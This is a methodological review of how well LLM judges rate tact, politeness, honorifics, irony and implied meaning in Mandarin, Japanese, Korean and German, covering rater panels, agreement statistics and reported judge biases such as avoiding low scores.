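Native speakers are the obvious choice for judging tact, and there is some evidence that using them affects the ratings. In *Pragmatic Rating of L2 Refusal*, 50 native and 50 non-native teachers of English rated learners' written refusals in six situations. The native teachers drew on 11 criteria and cared most about whether the refusal gave a reason. The non-native teachers drew on six, cared most about politeness, scored more leniently and differed more among themselves. Still, an airline whose English emails go mainly to people with English as a second language might reasonably prefer non-native judges.

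Native speakers don't always agree either. *Variations in Rating Scale Functioning in Assessing Speech Act Production* (Li, Taguchi and Xiao, 2019) examined how two native speakers of Chinese scored learners' spoken requests, refusals and replies to compliments. The two interpreted the same scale differently, and the scale was too general to capture what mattered in each kind of speech act. With only two raters, it is also impossible to tell which one is unusual.

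Raters' age and education also affect their judgements. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) collected politeness ratings of English emails from 506 people. Those over 65 rated the same email about 0.21 points higher than those aged 18 to 25, and people with degrees rated it lower than people who had finished only high school. The original emails averaged 2.8 and revised versions 3.6, so the age gap is about a quarter of the difference that revision made. A panel of students could easily give a company's emails lower ratings than its customers would.

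Whether a word is polite can depend on the region. Xiǎojiě, "Miss", is an ordinary polite form of address in Taiwan, but in much of mainland China it can suggest a sex worker. A panel that judges forms of address therefore needs a stricter requirement than "native speaker of Mandarin".

The choice between experts and ordinary readers depends on the criterion. Experts suit criteria based on grammatical rules, since a linguist will catch a misused humble verb in Japanese that a customer senses only as awkwardness. Customers know better whether a refusal offends them. For empathy, counsellors and the public may want different things from the same reply. Training non-experts doesn't always help. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that trained annotators of evaluative language in English, all non-native speakers, agreed too poorly for their labels to be used to train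 a classifier, and that labels from language models didn't solve the problem.

### How many raters each text needs

One person's rating contains a good deal of chance: mood, attention, a bad experience with a similar email. Averaging removes much of it, and a standard formula from test theory, the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts how much:

rₙ = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Here r is the correlation between two single raters, and rₙ is the expected correlation between the averages of two similar groups of n raters. The 506 email raters had an alpha of 0.43. If r is about that high, averages of three raters will correlate at 0.69, averages of five at 0.79 and averages of ten at 0.88. Multilingual studies commonly use three raters per text, but that is rather few for judging tact.

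Averaging people's ratings can also make a model judge look better than it is. Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings comes from real differences between texts and half from personal noise, so that any two people's ratings correlate at 0.50. A model exactly as noisy as one person would correlate at about 0.65 with the average of five people's ratings, because averaging removes most of the noise. A researcher who compared 0.65 with 0.50 would wrongly report that the model is more reliable than people. The fair comparison correlates each person's ratings with the average of the other four, which gives 0.63.

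*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of correction to three collections of texts about software, such as the notes programmers attach to changes in their code. The judges that earlier studies had reported as best all fell below the corrected human baseline overall. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

The corrected comparison can still mislead if researchers look only at the texts that divided the panel. Those texts were selected because the raters disagreed on them, so an outsider who played no part in the selection looks better than the raters do. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place, that person gained the same apparent advantage on disputed code summaries as GPT-4-turbo had. The corrected baseline needs at least four raters per text to work well. Six allow a cleaner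 test, in which three raters identify the disputed texts and the other three supply the scores. None of this work concerns tact, but the same statistical problem arises wherever people disagree. Even for code summaries, all six raters gave the same score for how well a summary described the code change in only 8.5% of cases.

Some disagreement arises because the form allows only one answer. Suppose 40% of a panel consider a refusal clearly tactful and 60% think "tactful" and "not tactful" are both defensible. If the second group choose at random, 70% of the panel will tick "tactful". If they are cautious and tick it only one time in ten, the figure is 46%, and the majority label changes although nobody's opinion has. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that people and models may resolve such cases differently, so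 agreement on forced answers can favour the wrong judge. They compared five commercial models on rating toxic comments, and the judge picked by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one picked after allowing for this effect. A simple fix is to let raters tick every label they find reasonable, or to add a "could be either" option.

### What GPT-4 did where people disagreed

Two early studies are usually cited as evidence that language models judge less well outside English. Both tested GPT-4, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but the weaknesses they found are still worth checking for.

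Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4's scores with more than 20,000 human judgements of generated text, with three annotators for each text. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.98 with one another in English and 0.91 in Japanese. GPT-4's agreement with their majority vote was 0.97 in English and 0.78 in Japanese. Most quality scores ran from 0 to 2, and GPT-4 usually gave a 2, even where the annotators disagreed or scored lower. In Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, the annotators disagreed in 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1 in those cases. When the researchers shuffled a tenth of the words in documents written from a short prompt, GPT-4 did not lower its score for how natural the Chinese or Japanese sounded.

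Most of the texts in that study were good, so a judge that gave everything full marks would have agreed with people most of the time, as Hada and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no demographic information about the annotators, so it is impossible to tell whether a Japanese text the annotators disagreed about was ambiguous or struck older and younger readers differently.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) chose their panel more carefully for *PARIKSHA*, which covers ten Indian languages. They hired native speakers through Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities. Three people judged each item, and the majority vote became the standard. Half of the questions concerned local culture, such as why film actors enter politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. The figures below are Fleiss' kappas.

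| Task and questions | People with one another | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two replies, other questions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Choosing the better of two replies, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring one reply, other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Scoring one reply, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Comparing GPT-4's agreement with human agreement suggests that its two drops may have different causes. In the pairwise task, people also agreed less on cultural questions, so much of GPT-4's drop may reflect harder questions. That doesn't explain its 0.13 drop on single scores, where human agreement hardly changed.

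More recent results are better but uneven. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), model judges agreed with people about whether answers to riddles were correct at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the agreement between people. But they rejected 25% to 29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with only about 5% of the answers that people had simply marked correct. A model judging tact could likewise accept one form of condolence and reject others that are just as acceptable, and a high overall agreement score would hide this. *M-GATE* (2026), which covers grammar and translation, reports that judges' average scores tracked people's at least as closely in languages with little training data as in other languages. It also found that three judges agreed with one another (alpha 0.82) more than three people did (0.69), while a single judge and a single person correlated at only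 about 0.65, so agreement among several models is no substitute for a human panel.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the same content in 23 languages and still found more generous scores in languages with less training data. But Japanese was among the languages that GPT-4.1-mini, one of the newer judges in the study, scored most strictly, so the 2023 result for Japanese should not be taken as a general rule.

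### Two panels with opposite standards

All these studies treat the raters for a language as a single group. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recruited two groups and kept them separate. Their benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 626 items, each consisting of an image and a question about taste or appropriateness to answer from 1 to 5. Half of the images show American subjects and half show mainland Chinese ones, in matching pairs of food, clothing, buildings and so on. They made all the images with one image generator to keep lighting and composition alike. They suggest that the groups might disagree about convenience-store food, for example, because Americans tend to associate it with low quality, while people in mainland China tend to associate it with fresh, dependable meals.

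Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored the items. Each panel was consistent (alpha was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese), but the two panels' scores correlated at −0.12 and differed by an average of 1.77 points, rising to 2.89 for Chinese food. Both panels agreed on which culture each image showed, so the raters had not misunderstood the images.

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues then tested six judges that can read images. Three come from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). The table shows the judges' average error in points against each panel, and how far apart the panels were.

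| Images | Judges' error, US panel | Judges' error, Chinese panel | Difference between panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |

Each panel gave images of its own culture higher scores than the other panel did, and in both rows the model judges' scores were closer to those of the more generous panel. The main reason is that the judges rarely gave low scores. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of their scores were 1 or 2. The American panel gave 213 items an average of 2 or less, and the judges gave those items a 1 or 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

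Averaging all ten raters would have hidden the disagreement between the two panels. On Chinese images, a judge that always scored at the midpoint between the panels would have had no error against the combined average, yet would have missed each panel by more than a point. Using human agreement as the benchmark would not have helped, because weighted kappa between the two panels was below zero. The best judge exceeded that benchmark with a kappa of only 0.27 with the panel it matched better.

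Two common remedies did little. The first was a persona, an instruction to answer as a typical American or Chinese person. When the persona matched the culture in the image, the judges' error against that culture's panel was 0.81, compared with 1.09 when it didn't. But an American persona didn't make the judges rate Chinese images as the American panel did. Five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese panel's ratings under every persona, and only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint between the two panels. The smallest error for any combination of model and prompt was 1.26 against American ratings of Chinese images, compared with 0.59 and 0.68 against the panels' ratings of their own cultures. The second remedy, writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English, made very little difference. The developer's country also made very little difference.

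The second remedy was to put five scored examples in the prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5, so the judges saw examples of low scores. On Chinese images, the share of 1s and 2s stayed at 11% to 13%, the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, and the judges' scores moved further from the American panel's. The results were nearly the same whether the scores in the examples came from Americans or Chinese. A few examples from the right panel may not teach a judge that panel's standards.

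Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges have two separate faults: they avoid low scores, and they lean towards one culture's norms even after the first fault is partly corrected. The evidence for the first is much stronger. Even with the most effective American persona, the judges gave a 3 or more to roughly three quarters of the items that the American panel disliked. Because they still gave so few low scores, the remaining lean could be a result of the first fault.

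The direction of the lean is weak evidence of the judges' taste. Lee and colleagues chose many of the items because they were likely to split the panels, and a judge that avoids low scores will more closely match whichever panel rated its items more generously. A different selection could have made the same judges lean towards the American panel. For the same reason, −0.12 is not an estimate of how far American and Chinese taste diverge in general.

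The ten raters were also unusual in that all were between 24 and 30, knew both cultures and were recruited through social media groups connected to universities. Lee and colleagues think this familiarity probably narrowed the gap between the panels. A check with 60 real photographs reproduced the pattern more weakly, so the image generator doesn't explain it. But the study included no emails, refusals or condolences, and it can't show how a judge would rate a Mandarin text. The advice to report a judge's agreement with each panel separately does carry over to text. A team serving both Shanghai and Taipei would then publish two figures, although only a formal equivalence test could show whether a score of 4 means the same to both panels.

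### When the raters are prejudiced

Even a large panel of native speakers can be a questionable standard. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter or a longer deadline, or declined a request, along with versions of the same emails that native speakers had rewritten. Each of 1,536 native speakers read one email without being told anything about its writer, then scored the writer from 1 to 5 on nine qualities in three groups: fluency (such as "clear"), status (such as "intelligent") and solidarity, which covers "approachable", "trustworthy" and "considerate".

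The learners' versions scored lower by 1.11 points on fluency, 0.57 on status and 0.49 on solidarity. The lower fluency score is unsurprising and may be fair, but the raters also rated the writers as less intelligent and less kind, although the emails said the same things.

Six model judges rated 145 of the pairs in April 2026, and all six marked the learners down on all three scales. GPT-5.4 came close to the human penalty on fluency (0.95) and slightly exceeded it on status (0.62). On solidarity, every judge's penalty was smaller than the human one, and the Japanese model PLaMo Prime 2.1 came closest, at 0.38. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the writer's competence, even though they marked it down, so anyone reading only the explanations would have missed the bias.

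All six model judges also rated learners differently depending on their first language, while the human raters showed no significant difference. Orita and colleagues suggest that models focus more on the text and people more on the writer's status as an outsider. That may be right, but one of the human results narrowly missed significance. Each person also read only one email, which makes the human ratings much noisier than a model's, so the study could have missed a small difference in them.

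When a model judges tact, higher agreement with native speakers can mean that it reproduces their prejudice more closely. GPT-5.4 would look better than the small open models in a standard validation partly because its penalty for learners is closer in size to the one people apply. The usual safeguards don't catch this problem. The panel was large, consisted of native speakers and was blind to the writer's identity, and removing names from the emails would have changed nothing.

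However, tact is partly a matter of how a message comes across, so a judge of perceived tact should predict readers' perceptions, including unfair ones. If a hotel wants to know whether its Japanese emails will seem considerate to guests, a judge that doesn't account for how guests react to clumsy phrasing will give the wrong answer. By that standard, the judges' smaller penalty on solidarity is a prediction error, not a sign of fairness. Part of the human penalty may also be deserved, because the native rewriters may have corrected the register as well as the grammar. A learner who picks the wrong honorific can seem inconsiderate even to an unprejudiced reader.

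The reply holds for the hotel, which is asking about its readers, but not for a university or employer that uses the score to assess the email's writer. There, the fact that native speakers will think less of her is a reason to distrust the panel. These users need a different standard, such as raters who answer specific questions about the message (does it give a reason? does it leave the teacher room to refuse?) instead of recording an impression of the writer. They can also measure the penalty directly by running the judge on pairs like those of Orita and colleagues.

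## Testing judgements of politeness, honorifics and implied meaning

In results from 2026, several LLM judges did little better on Korean verb endings than if they had approved every one, while newer models correctly classified Mandarin dialogues as polite, rude or mock-polite about four times in five. One might expect judges to do better on speech levels than on sarcasm, because a Korean verb ending marks the speech level explicitly, while readers have to infer what a sarcastic compliment means.

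### Korean speech levels

In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), from the South Korean university KAIST and BMW, studied Korean voice assistants for cars. The manufacturer picks a speech level, and the assistant must use it in every sentence. Three people labelled each of 803 items, and the researchers compared LLM judges with the majority vote. Only 251 of the items concern speech levels, and the rest cover matters such as brevity and safety.

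The speech-level items use three levels: hae (casual), haeyo (everyday polite) and hapsyo (formal). People and model judges each answered yes or no on whether a reply kept to the required level. The judges were eight models from 2024 and 2025, mostly small or cheap ones.

| Required level | Items | People with one another (kappa) | Judges alone (share correct) | Judges after a check of endings (share correct) |
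|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hae | 101 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Haeyo | 96 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Hapsyo | 54 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The judges' average agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.94 across the three levels. These figures are plain percentage agreement, so they aren't comparable with the kappas in the human column.

The average of 0.56 for hapsyo is worse than it looks. People accepted 21 of the 54 hapsyo replies, so a judge that accepted every reply would score 0.39. Claude 3 Haiku and two Korean models, HCX-DASH-002 and Kanana 1.5, each scored exactly that. GPT-5-mini scored only 0.48, though Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.81. Haeyo and hapsyo are both polite, and the judges often failed to tell them apart. The assistants also confused the two when they wrote replies, so the judges were weakest at catching the mistake the manufacturer most needed them to catch.

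The check that fixed this uses GPT-4o-mini to split the reply into sentences, then applies a rule that compares the end of each sentence with a short list of endings for each level. The ending -yo marks haeyo, for example, while -da, -kka and -o are typical of hapsyo. If any sentence has an ending that belongs to another level and not to the required one, the reply fails at once. A reply that passes goes on to the LLM judge, which can still reject it.

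Suppose a manufacturer has chosen the formal hapsyo style and the assistant replies, "Gyeongnoreul byeongyeonghaesseumnida. Sip bun deo geollyeoyo." ("I have changed the route. It will take ten minutes longer.") The first sentence uses that style, but the second ends in -yo, so the reply fails. A judge that rates only overall politeness would probably pass it.

The high agreement with people seems to come almost entirely from the rule. The three judges that had apparently accepted everything matched people on all 54 hapsyo items once the rule ran first, so the rule alone would have got every item right. DeepSeek V3.1 reached only 0.87, probably because the rule can reject a bad reply but can't overturn the judge's rejection of a good one.

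Jeong and colleagues added the rule after seeing the judges fail, and they appear to have measured the improvement on the same labelled items, so 0.94 may be slightly too high for new text. The lists also overlap. LoCar counts the plain ganda ("goes") as hae and the formal gamnida as hapsyo, but both end in -da, so the LLM judge still has to tell them apart.

### The right form for the wrong person

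The rule compares endings with a level fixed in advance, without information about who is listening. An assistant set to hae would pass even if it spoke flawless hae to an elderly stranger. That is acceptable in a car, where the manufacturer has already chosen the level, but it is not enough for judging emails. Korean speakers choose a level according to their relationship with the listener, as *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) explains in describing dialogue data for a banking app.

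The rule also doesn't check for the separate marker of respect for the person a sentence is about. If someone tells a friend that her grandmother has come and says wasseo instead of osyeosseo, the marker is missing, but the rule still accepts the sentence as correct hae because it ends in -eo.

One type of item in J-PragEval, a Japanese test set in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), specifies the relationship between a speaker and a listener, such as a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. The model must complete a sentence with the right verb form. The wrong options have the same meaning but the wrong register. The researchers wrote the items themselves from standard descriptions of Japanese and dropped those with too little agreement among annotators.

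Choosing a verb form is easier than assessing a whole email, but the same design would work for testing judges. A researcher could give the judge the same email twice, addressed once to a close friend and once to the client's manager. A judge that gave both versions the same politeness score would not be accounting for the relationship, even if it could choose the right verb forms.

### False assumptions in German

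A presupposition is an assumption built into a sentence. A customer who asks "Why did you cancel my order?" presupposes that the shop cancelled it. If the shop didn't cancel it, a warm apology for the cancellation is polite but wrong. The judge can't tell from the grammar of the question that the assumption is false, so it has to compare the question with the facts.

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, asked whether models that judge such language well also write it well. They compared 14 models from 2025 and earlier as "listeners", which judge text, and "speakers", which produce it. Two of their three tasks were in German. (The other, on logical deduction, was in English.)

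In one German task, the prompts contained false assumptions about politics. As a speaker, the model answered the prompt and succeeded if it rejected the assumption. As a listener, it received the prompt, a statement of the false assumption and an answer, and had to label the answer as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or unclear. It succeeded if its label matched the human annotators' label.

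The other German task tested the use of small words that carry assumptions. People say "the sun" because there is only one, and "a sun" wrongly suggests that there are others. The model chose between two such words to fill a gap when acting as a speaker, and judged whether a finished sentence was appropriate when acting as a listener.

| Task | Model | Correct as listener | Correct as speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
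| False assumptions (scenarios) | Mistral-7B | 33% | 2% |
| False assumptions (scenarios) | GPT-4o | 78% | 84% |
| False assumptions (claims) | Mistral-7B | 38% | 10% |
| False assumptions (claims) | GPT-4o | 63% | 38% |
| Choice of small words | Qwen3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| Choice of small words | GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| Choice of small words | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |
| Choice of small words | GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |

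Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models judge better than they write, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Mistral-7B's 33% is what a model would average by picking one of the three labels at random. The listener is also given the false assumption, while the speaker has to detect it. About a third of Qwen3-14B's gap-filling answers broke the required format and seem to have been counted as failures.

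The last two rows matter more for choosing a judge. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, yet misjudged 14% and 18% of the finished sentences. A developer who picked either model because it always chose the right German word would have overestimated how accurately it judges German sentences.

The results for individual items are similar. In the gap-filling task, GPT-4o chose the right word for 64% of the items that it had judged correctly and 100% of those that it had misjudged, so choosing the right word was not a sign that its judgement of an item was correct.

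On the false-assumption scenarios, GPT-4o's errors as a judge fell almost entirely on questions that it also answered badly as a speaker. Of the items it misjudged, it had answered only 3% correctly. A company that used GPT-4o to check GPT-4o's replies would therefore risk missing the mistakes it was looking for.

### Remarks that only hint

Politeness theory distinguishes four strategies: speaking bluntly ("bald on-record"), softening a remark with friendliness, softening it with deference, and only hinting ("off-record"). In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to label these strategies in games of Werewolf, in which players accuse one another of being secret killers. Their data are in English, so the result below is not direct evidence about Mandarin or Japanese, but it shows how a test of indirectness can go wrong.

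The judge, apparently GPT Luna 5.6, agreed with two human researchers on 91% of 43 rewritten remarks from the game (kappa 0.88). When Li and colleagues tried it on 135 items from an earlier collection of feedback on performances such as recitals and presentations, agreement fell to 70% (kappa 0.59). The judge correctly labelled all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to information that the annotators had and the judge lacked. The earlier collection recorded each speaker's private opinion, and the annotators could see it. If a speaker had privately rated a recital 0 out of 3 and told the performer "It was interesting", the annotators labelled the remark as off-record criticism. The judge saw only the remark, which could have been sincere.

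This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving the judge the private ratings. There were also only fourteen items, so even if the collection is a fair sample, the judge's true success rate on off-record remarks could be anywhere from almost zero to about one in three. Even the top of that range is poor, and no one could have seen this from the overall figure of 70%.

A Mandarin test could easily have the same flaw. Someone who answers an invitation with gǎitiān ba ("another day, then") may be declining or may want to meet another day. If the human raters are told that the writer has already decided not to come but the judge isn't, the test measures the judge's lack of information as much as its lack of skill. The judge and the raters should get the same background. In a customer-service test, that should include what the company has decided.

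People also disagree about whether a polite version of a remark keeps its meaning. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite remarks in each of the four styles. The two researchers agreed well about which strategy a rewrite used (kappa 0.77) but hardly at all about whether it kept the original meaning (kappa 0.14). Both thought the meaning was kept in only 1 of 13 off-record versions. One off-record version changed a direct accusation that a player looked like a wolf into an offer to let everyone else decide what the pattern meant. A reader could easily miss the accusation in that version, though it may be tactful.

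### Mock politeness in Mandarin

Zhang and colleagues' 100 Chinese dialogues, described earlier, include rude remarks in polite wording, such as the one about the busy man who graced a barbecue restaurant with his presence. For their February 2026 study, they asked six models to label each dialogue as polite, impolite or mock-polite. They used four prompts: instructions alone, instructions with one example of each category, instructions with definitions, and instructions with both. The table gives the share of correct labels.

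| Model | Plain | Examples | Definitions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 86% | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen-Max | 72% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 78% | 87% | 78% | 87% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 86% | 81% | 91% | 86% |
| Kimi-K2 | 82% | 78% | 85% | 88% |

With 100 dialogues, an accuracy of about 80% has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models did better than American ones, but GPT-5.1 was the only American model they tested, and with the plain prompt it scored higher than both Qwen models.

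GPT-5.1's drop from 81% to 70% when it was given examples is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples may have been a poor match for the rest of the set. The mock-polite example is a strange choice. In it, someone who is cooking tells a visitor to sit down because guests should be looked after, which many readers would take as ordinary hospitality.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the errors of only one model, Kimi-K2, whose main mistake was reading mock politeness as real politeness. They report this error at 8% to 10% with the plain prompt and with examples, and less often when the prompt included definitions. These percentages are probably shares of all 100 dialogues, because they also report an "accuracy" of 28% to 31% for impolite dialogues and call it highly stable. If about a third of the dialogues were mock-polite, Kimi-K2 misread roughly a quarter or more of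 them as polite.

The labels are a bigger worry because Zhang and colleagues do not report how well human raters agreed on them, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. Language models also wrote about 40 of the 100 dialogues, including the one in the barbecue restaurant. Sarcasm that a model writes on request is likely to be more obvious than sarcasm between people who know each other.

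### Irony that readers dispute

Chinese internet users call mocking a view while seeming to endorse it *yīnyáng guàiqì*. *CFMS* (2026) collects sarcastic Chinese posts with images because earlier sarcasm datasets mostly cover English and miss this style.

In *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, Zhou (2026) tested whether yinyang makes harmful content harder to detect. Zhou used language models to help write 300 statements in three versions (formal, casual and yinyang). Five models then labelled the statements as toxic, discriminatory or suspected misinformation. The models were GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3, MiMo-V2.5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, all as they stood in July 2026.

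The error rate rose from 10.9% for the formal versions to 23.5% for the yinyang ones. Most of the increase came from statements that were toxic or discriminated against a group, and the models usually erred towards a milder label. Kimi-K3's error rate stayed at about 2.7% in every version.

These error rates depend on whose labels count as correct. An AI model first assessed each statement, and Zhou's team then reviewed its assessments and decided the final labels. Three outside annotators rated a sample of 102 texts without seeing those labels. Their majority vote matched the team's labels closely on the formal texts (kappa 0.911), but only 52.9% of the time on the yinyang texts (kappa 0.299).

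On the 34 yinyang texts in that sample, the models were wrong 28.3% of the time by the team's labels, which an AI had helped to produce, and 52.4% of the time by the majority vote of outside annotators. As Zhou points out, errors rose under both standards, by 12.7 and 14.1 points. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but the absolute error rate for irony is unreliable because it depends heavily on whose labels are used.

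Zhou also tested ways to reduce these errors. Telling the models to classify the writer's real intention rather than the literal wording cut the yinyang error rate from 28.8% to 19.2% in the four models that received the instruction. A general request to be careful cut it by only about 2 points. Rewriting each statement in formal language before labelling it raised the rate by 21.9 points, even though the rewrites scored 4.23 out of 5 for keeping the meaning.

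The failed rewriting points to a risk in judging tact. Cleaning up a message or translating it into plain prose before a judge reads it may keep its literal meaning but remove the evidence of how its writer meant it.

The models also often labelled harmless irony as harmful. They did this for 60.2% of 80 neutral yinyang texts, even though "benign" was one of the options. Instructing them to look for real intentions raised the figure to 63.0%, a difference that could be chance. A judge with the same tendency could mark down friendly teasing between colleagues. However, Zhou's models were labelling content rather than grading replies, so their error rates don't carry over to tact scores.

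### Earlier tests of implied meaning

Listeners have to infer some implied meanings from the situation, without a politeness formula or ironic style to signal them. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests this in Mandarin, using 200 dialogues from the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*. In one, a young woman complains about her parents and lets slip that she sneaked out of the house. When challenged, she claims she meant that she had skated out, because the capital was covered in ice. The joke depends on 溜 (liū), which can mean both "sneak" and "skate", so it would be lost in an English translation.

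Models had to choose the implied meaning of a line from four options. GPT-4 answered 94.0% of the questions correctly in November 2023, while GPT-3.5 answered 55.0% correctly. Ten students averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32 questions. GPT-4 had therefore already reached human level on this task, at least when it was given possible answers.

Yue and colleagues also asked five models to explain the implied meaning of 32 lines in their own words, and people rated the explanations. GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.24 for reasonableness. CausalLM, which had chosen the right option 78.5% of the time, averaged only 2.33, about the same as a model that had chosen correctly 41.5% of the time. A model that can pick out a good interpretation may not be able to produce one, which a judge needs to do if it has to explain a low tact score.

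*MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares four languages, with 300 questions in each. In the Chinese version of one question, Wang Fang asks Zhang Wei why there are so many raisins in his kitchen, and he replies that his uncle lives in Xinjiang, meaning that his uncle sent them. The English version has oranges and an uncle in Florida.

| Model | English | German | Korean | Chinese |
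|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0% | 82.8% | 87.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 72.5% | 81.3% | 68.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 66.3% | 53.6% | 52.9% | 38.9% |

The Chinese results don't show that implied meaning is especially hard in Chinese, because some of the meaning may have been lost in translation. Park and colleagues wrote the questions in Korean and translated them with DeepL, then Korean linguists revised them and native speakers checked them. The two strongest models did best in Korean. GPT-4 scored 68.8% on the Chinese version of this test and 94.0% on the sitcom test, but the questions and the versions of GPT-4 differed, so a single score is weak evidence of how well a model grasps implied meaning in Mandarin.

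*Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, tested models on 120 questions in Korean. GPT-3.5 chose the literal meaning 53.6% of the time and the implied one 40%. Asking models to reason step by step tended to push them towards literal readings. Many prompts for model judges ask for reasons before a score, so it would be worth checking whether step-by-step reasoning still has this effect on current models.

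### Recognising a meaning and grading a reply

Nearly all of these tests ask a model to recognise something: a sarcastic line, a hint, an assumption. A judge of tact has to grade a reply, which requires a further step. Suppose a customer writes:

你们真贴心，让我等了三个小时。
("How thoughtful of you to make me wait three hours.")

The company's chatbot answers:

感谢您的认可！
("Thank you for your appreciation!")

A model could correctly label the customer's message as mock-polite and still give the reply full marks for courtesy, because the reply contains only courteous words. The studies of Mandarin mock politeness, irony and the sitcom would not detect this mistake. They also can't show whether a judge would prefer a short apology to a long one, or an apology with an explanation to one without.

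LoCar comes closer to testing judgements of implied meaning. For 80 of its items, it compares human and model judgements of whether the assistant's reply picked up what the driver wanted. For instance, a driver says he is tired and wants to get home but is nearly out of fuel. A good reply sets a course for home and offers to stop for fuel on the way. People accepted 36 of the 80 replies. The reported rates imply that the model judge accepted 24 of those and 6 that people had rejected, which gives a kappa of about 0.54. Agreement among people was 0.58.

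That looks close to the human agreement benchmark, though comparing the judge with a majority vote gave it an advantage. The items are also easier than most questions of tact. Jeong and colleagues include items in which drivers describe a function of the car without knowing its official name, and understanding them takes less inference than noticing a polite refusal.

Grading becomes even harder when every candidate reply is acceptable. In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) asked nine native speakers of Chinese and three of Japanese to rank replies from three versions of a writing assistant in each of ten matched situations. The study did not include an LLM judge. The Chinese speakers clearly preferred the version that asked the user a question when a missing fact could change the reply. The Japanese speakers' rankings showed no significant preference.

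The same version won in both languages in five of the ten situations. With three candidates, chance alone would produce about three matches, and three Japanese raters are too few to show what Japanese readers in general prefer. The raters' comments on their rankings are more informative. The two groups agreed mainly on how a reply should handle facts and commitments, and differed on brevity, clear boundaries and the amount of explanation. A judge could recognise every honorific and hint in these replies and still rank them differently from the people who read them.

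Pairs of situations would test the further step directly. The customer above could instead have written:

你们真贴心，还送了备用电池。
("How thoughtful of you to include a spare battery.")

A judge that can grade replies should accept "Thank you for your appreciation!" as a good answer in the battery example and mark it down in the three-hour wait example. A judge that rewards courteous wording alone will accept it in both, and so get exactly one of the two right. Native speakers can check each pair before the test.

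## Testing judgements of rhetoric, tone and literary style

People may prefer one of two polite, correct replies for its warmth, its wording or the order of its points. A model's accuracy in predicting these preferences depends heavily on the kind of text. In a 2025 test of Chinese writing, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice between two stories matched people's preference 80% of the time. For advertisements, speeches and other promotional texts, its choice matched only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

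### Tone in 47 language varieties

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Meta, tested judges in 47 language varieties, with separate sets for mainland China and Taiwan. Native speakers translated English prompt templates and filled them in with local places, holidays and nationalities. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick wrote two replies to each prompt, and at least three annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5, giving 6,423 scored pairs.

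Each pair tests one of four qualities. Fluency covers grammar, clarity and coherence. Tone covers whether a reply is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair. Localized tone covers local customs, including politeness, formality and humour. One of its prompts is about how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering. Localized factuality covers accuracy about the place in question.

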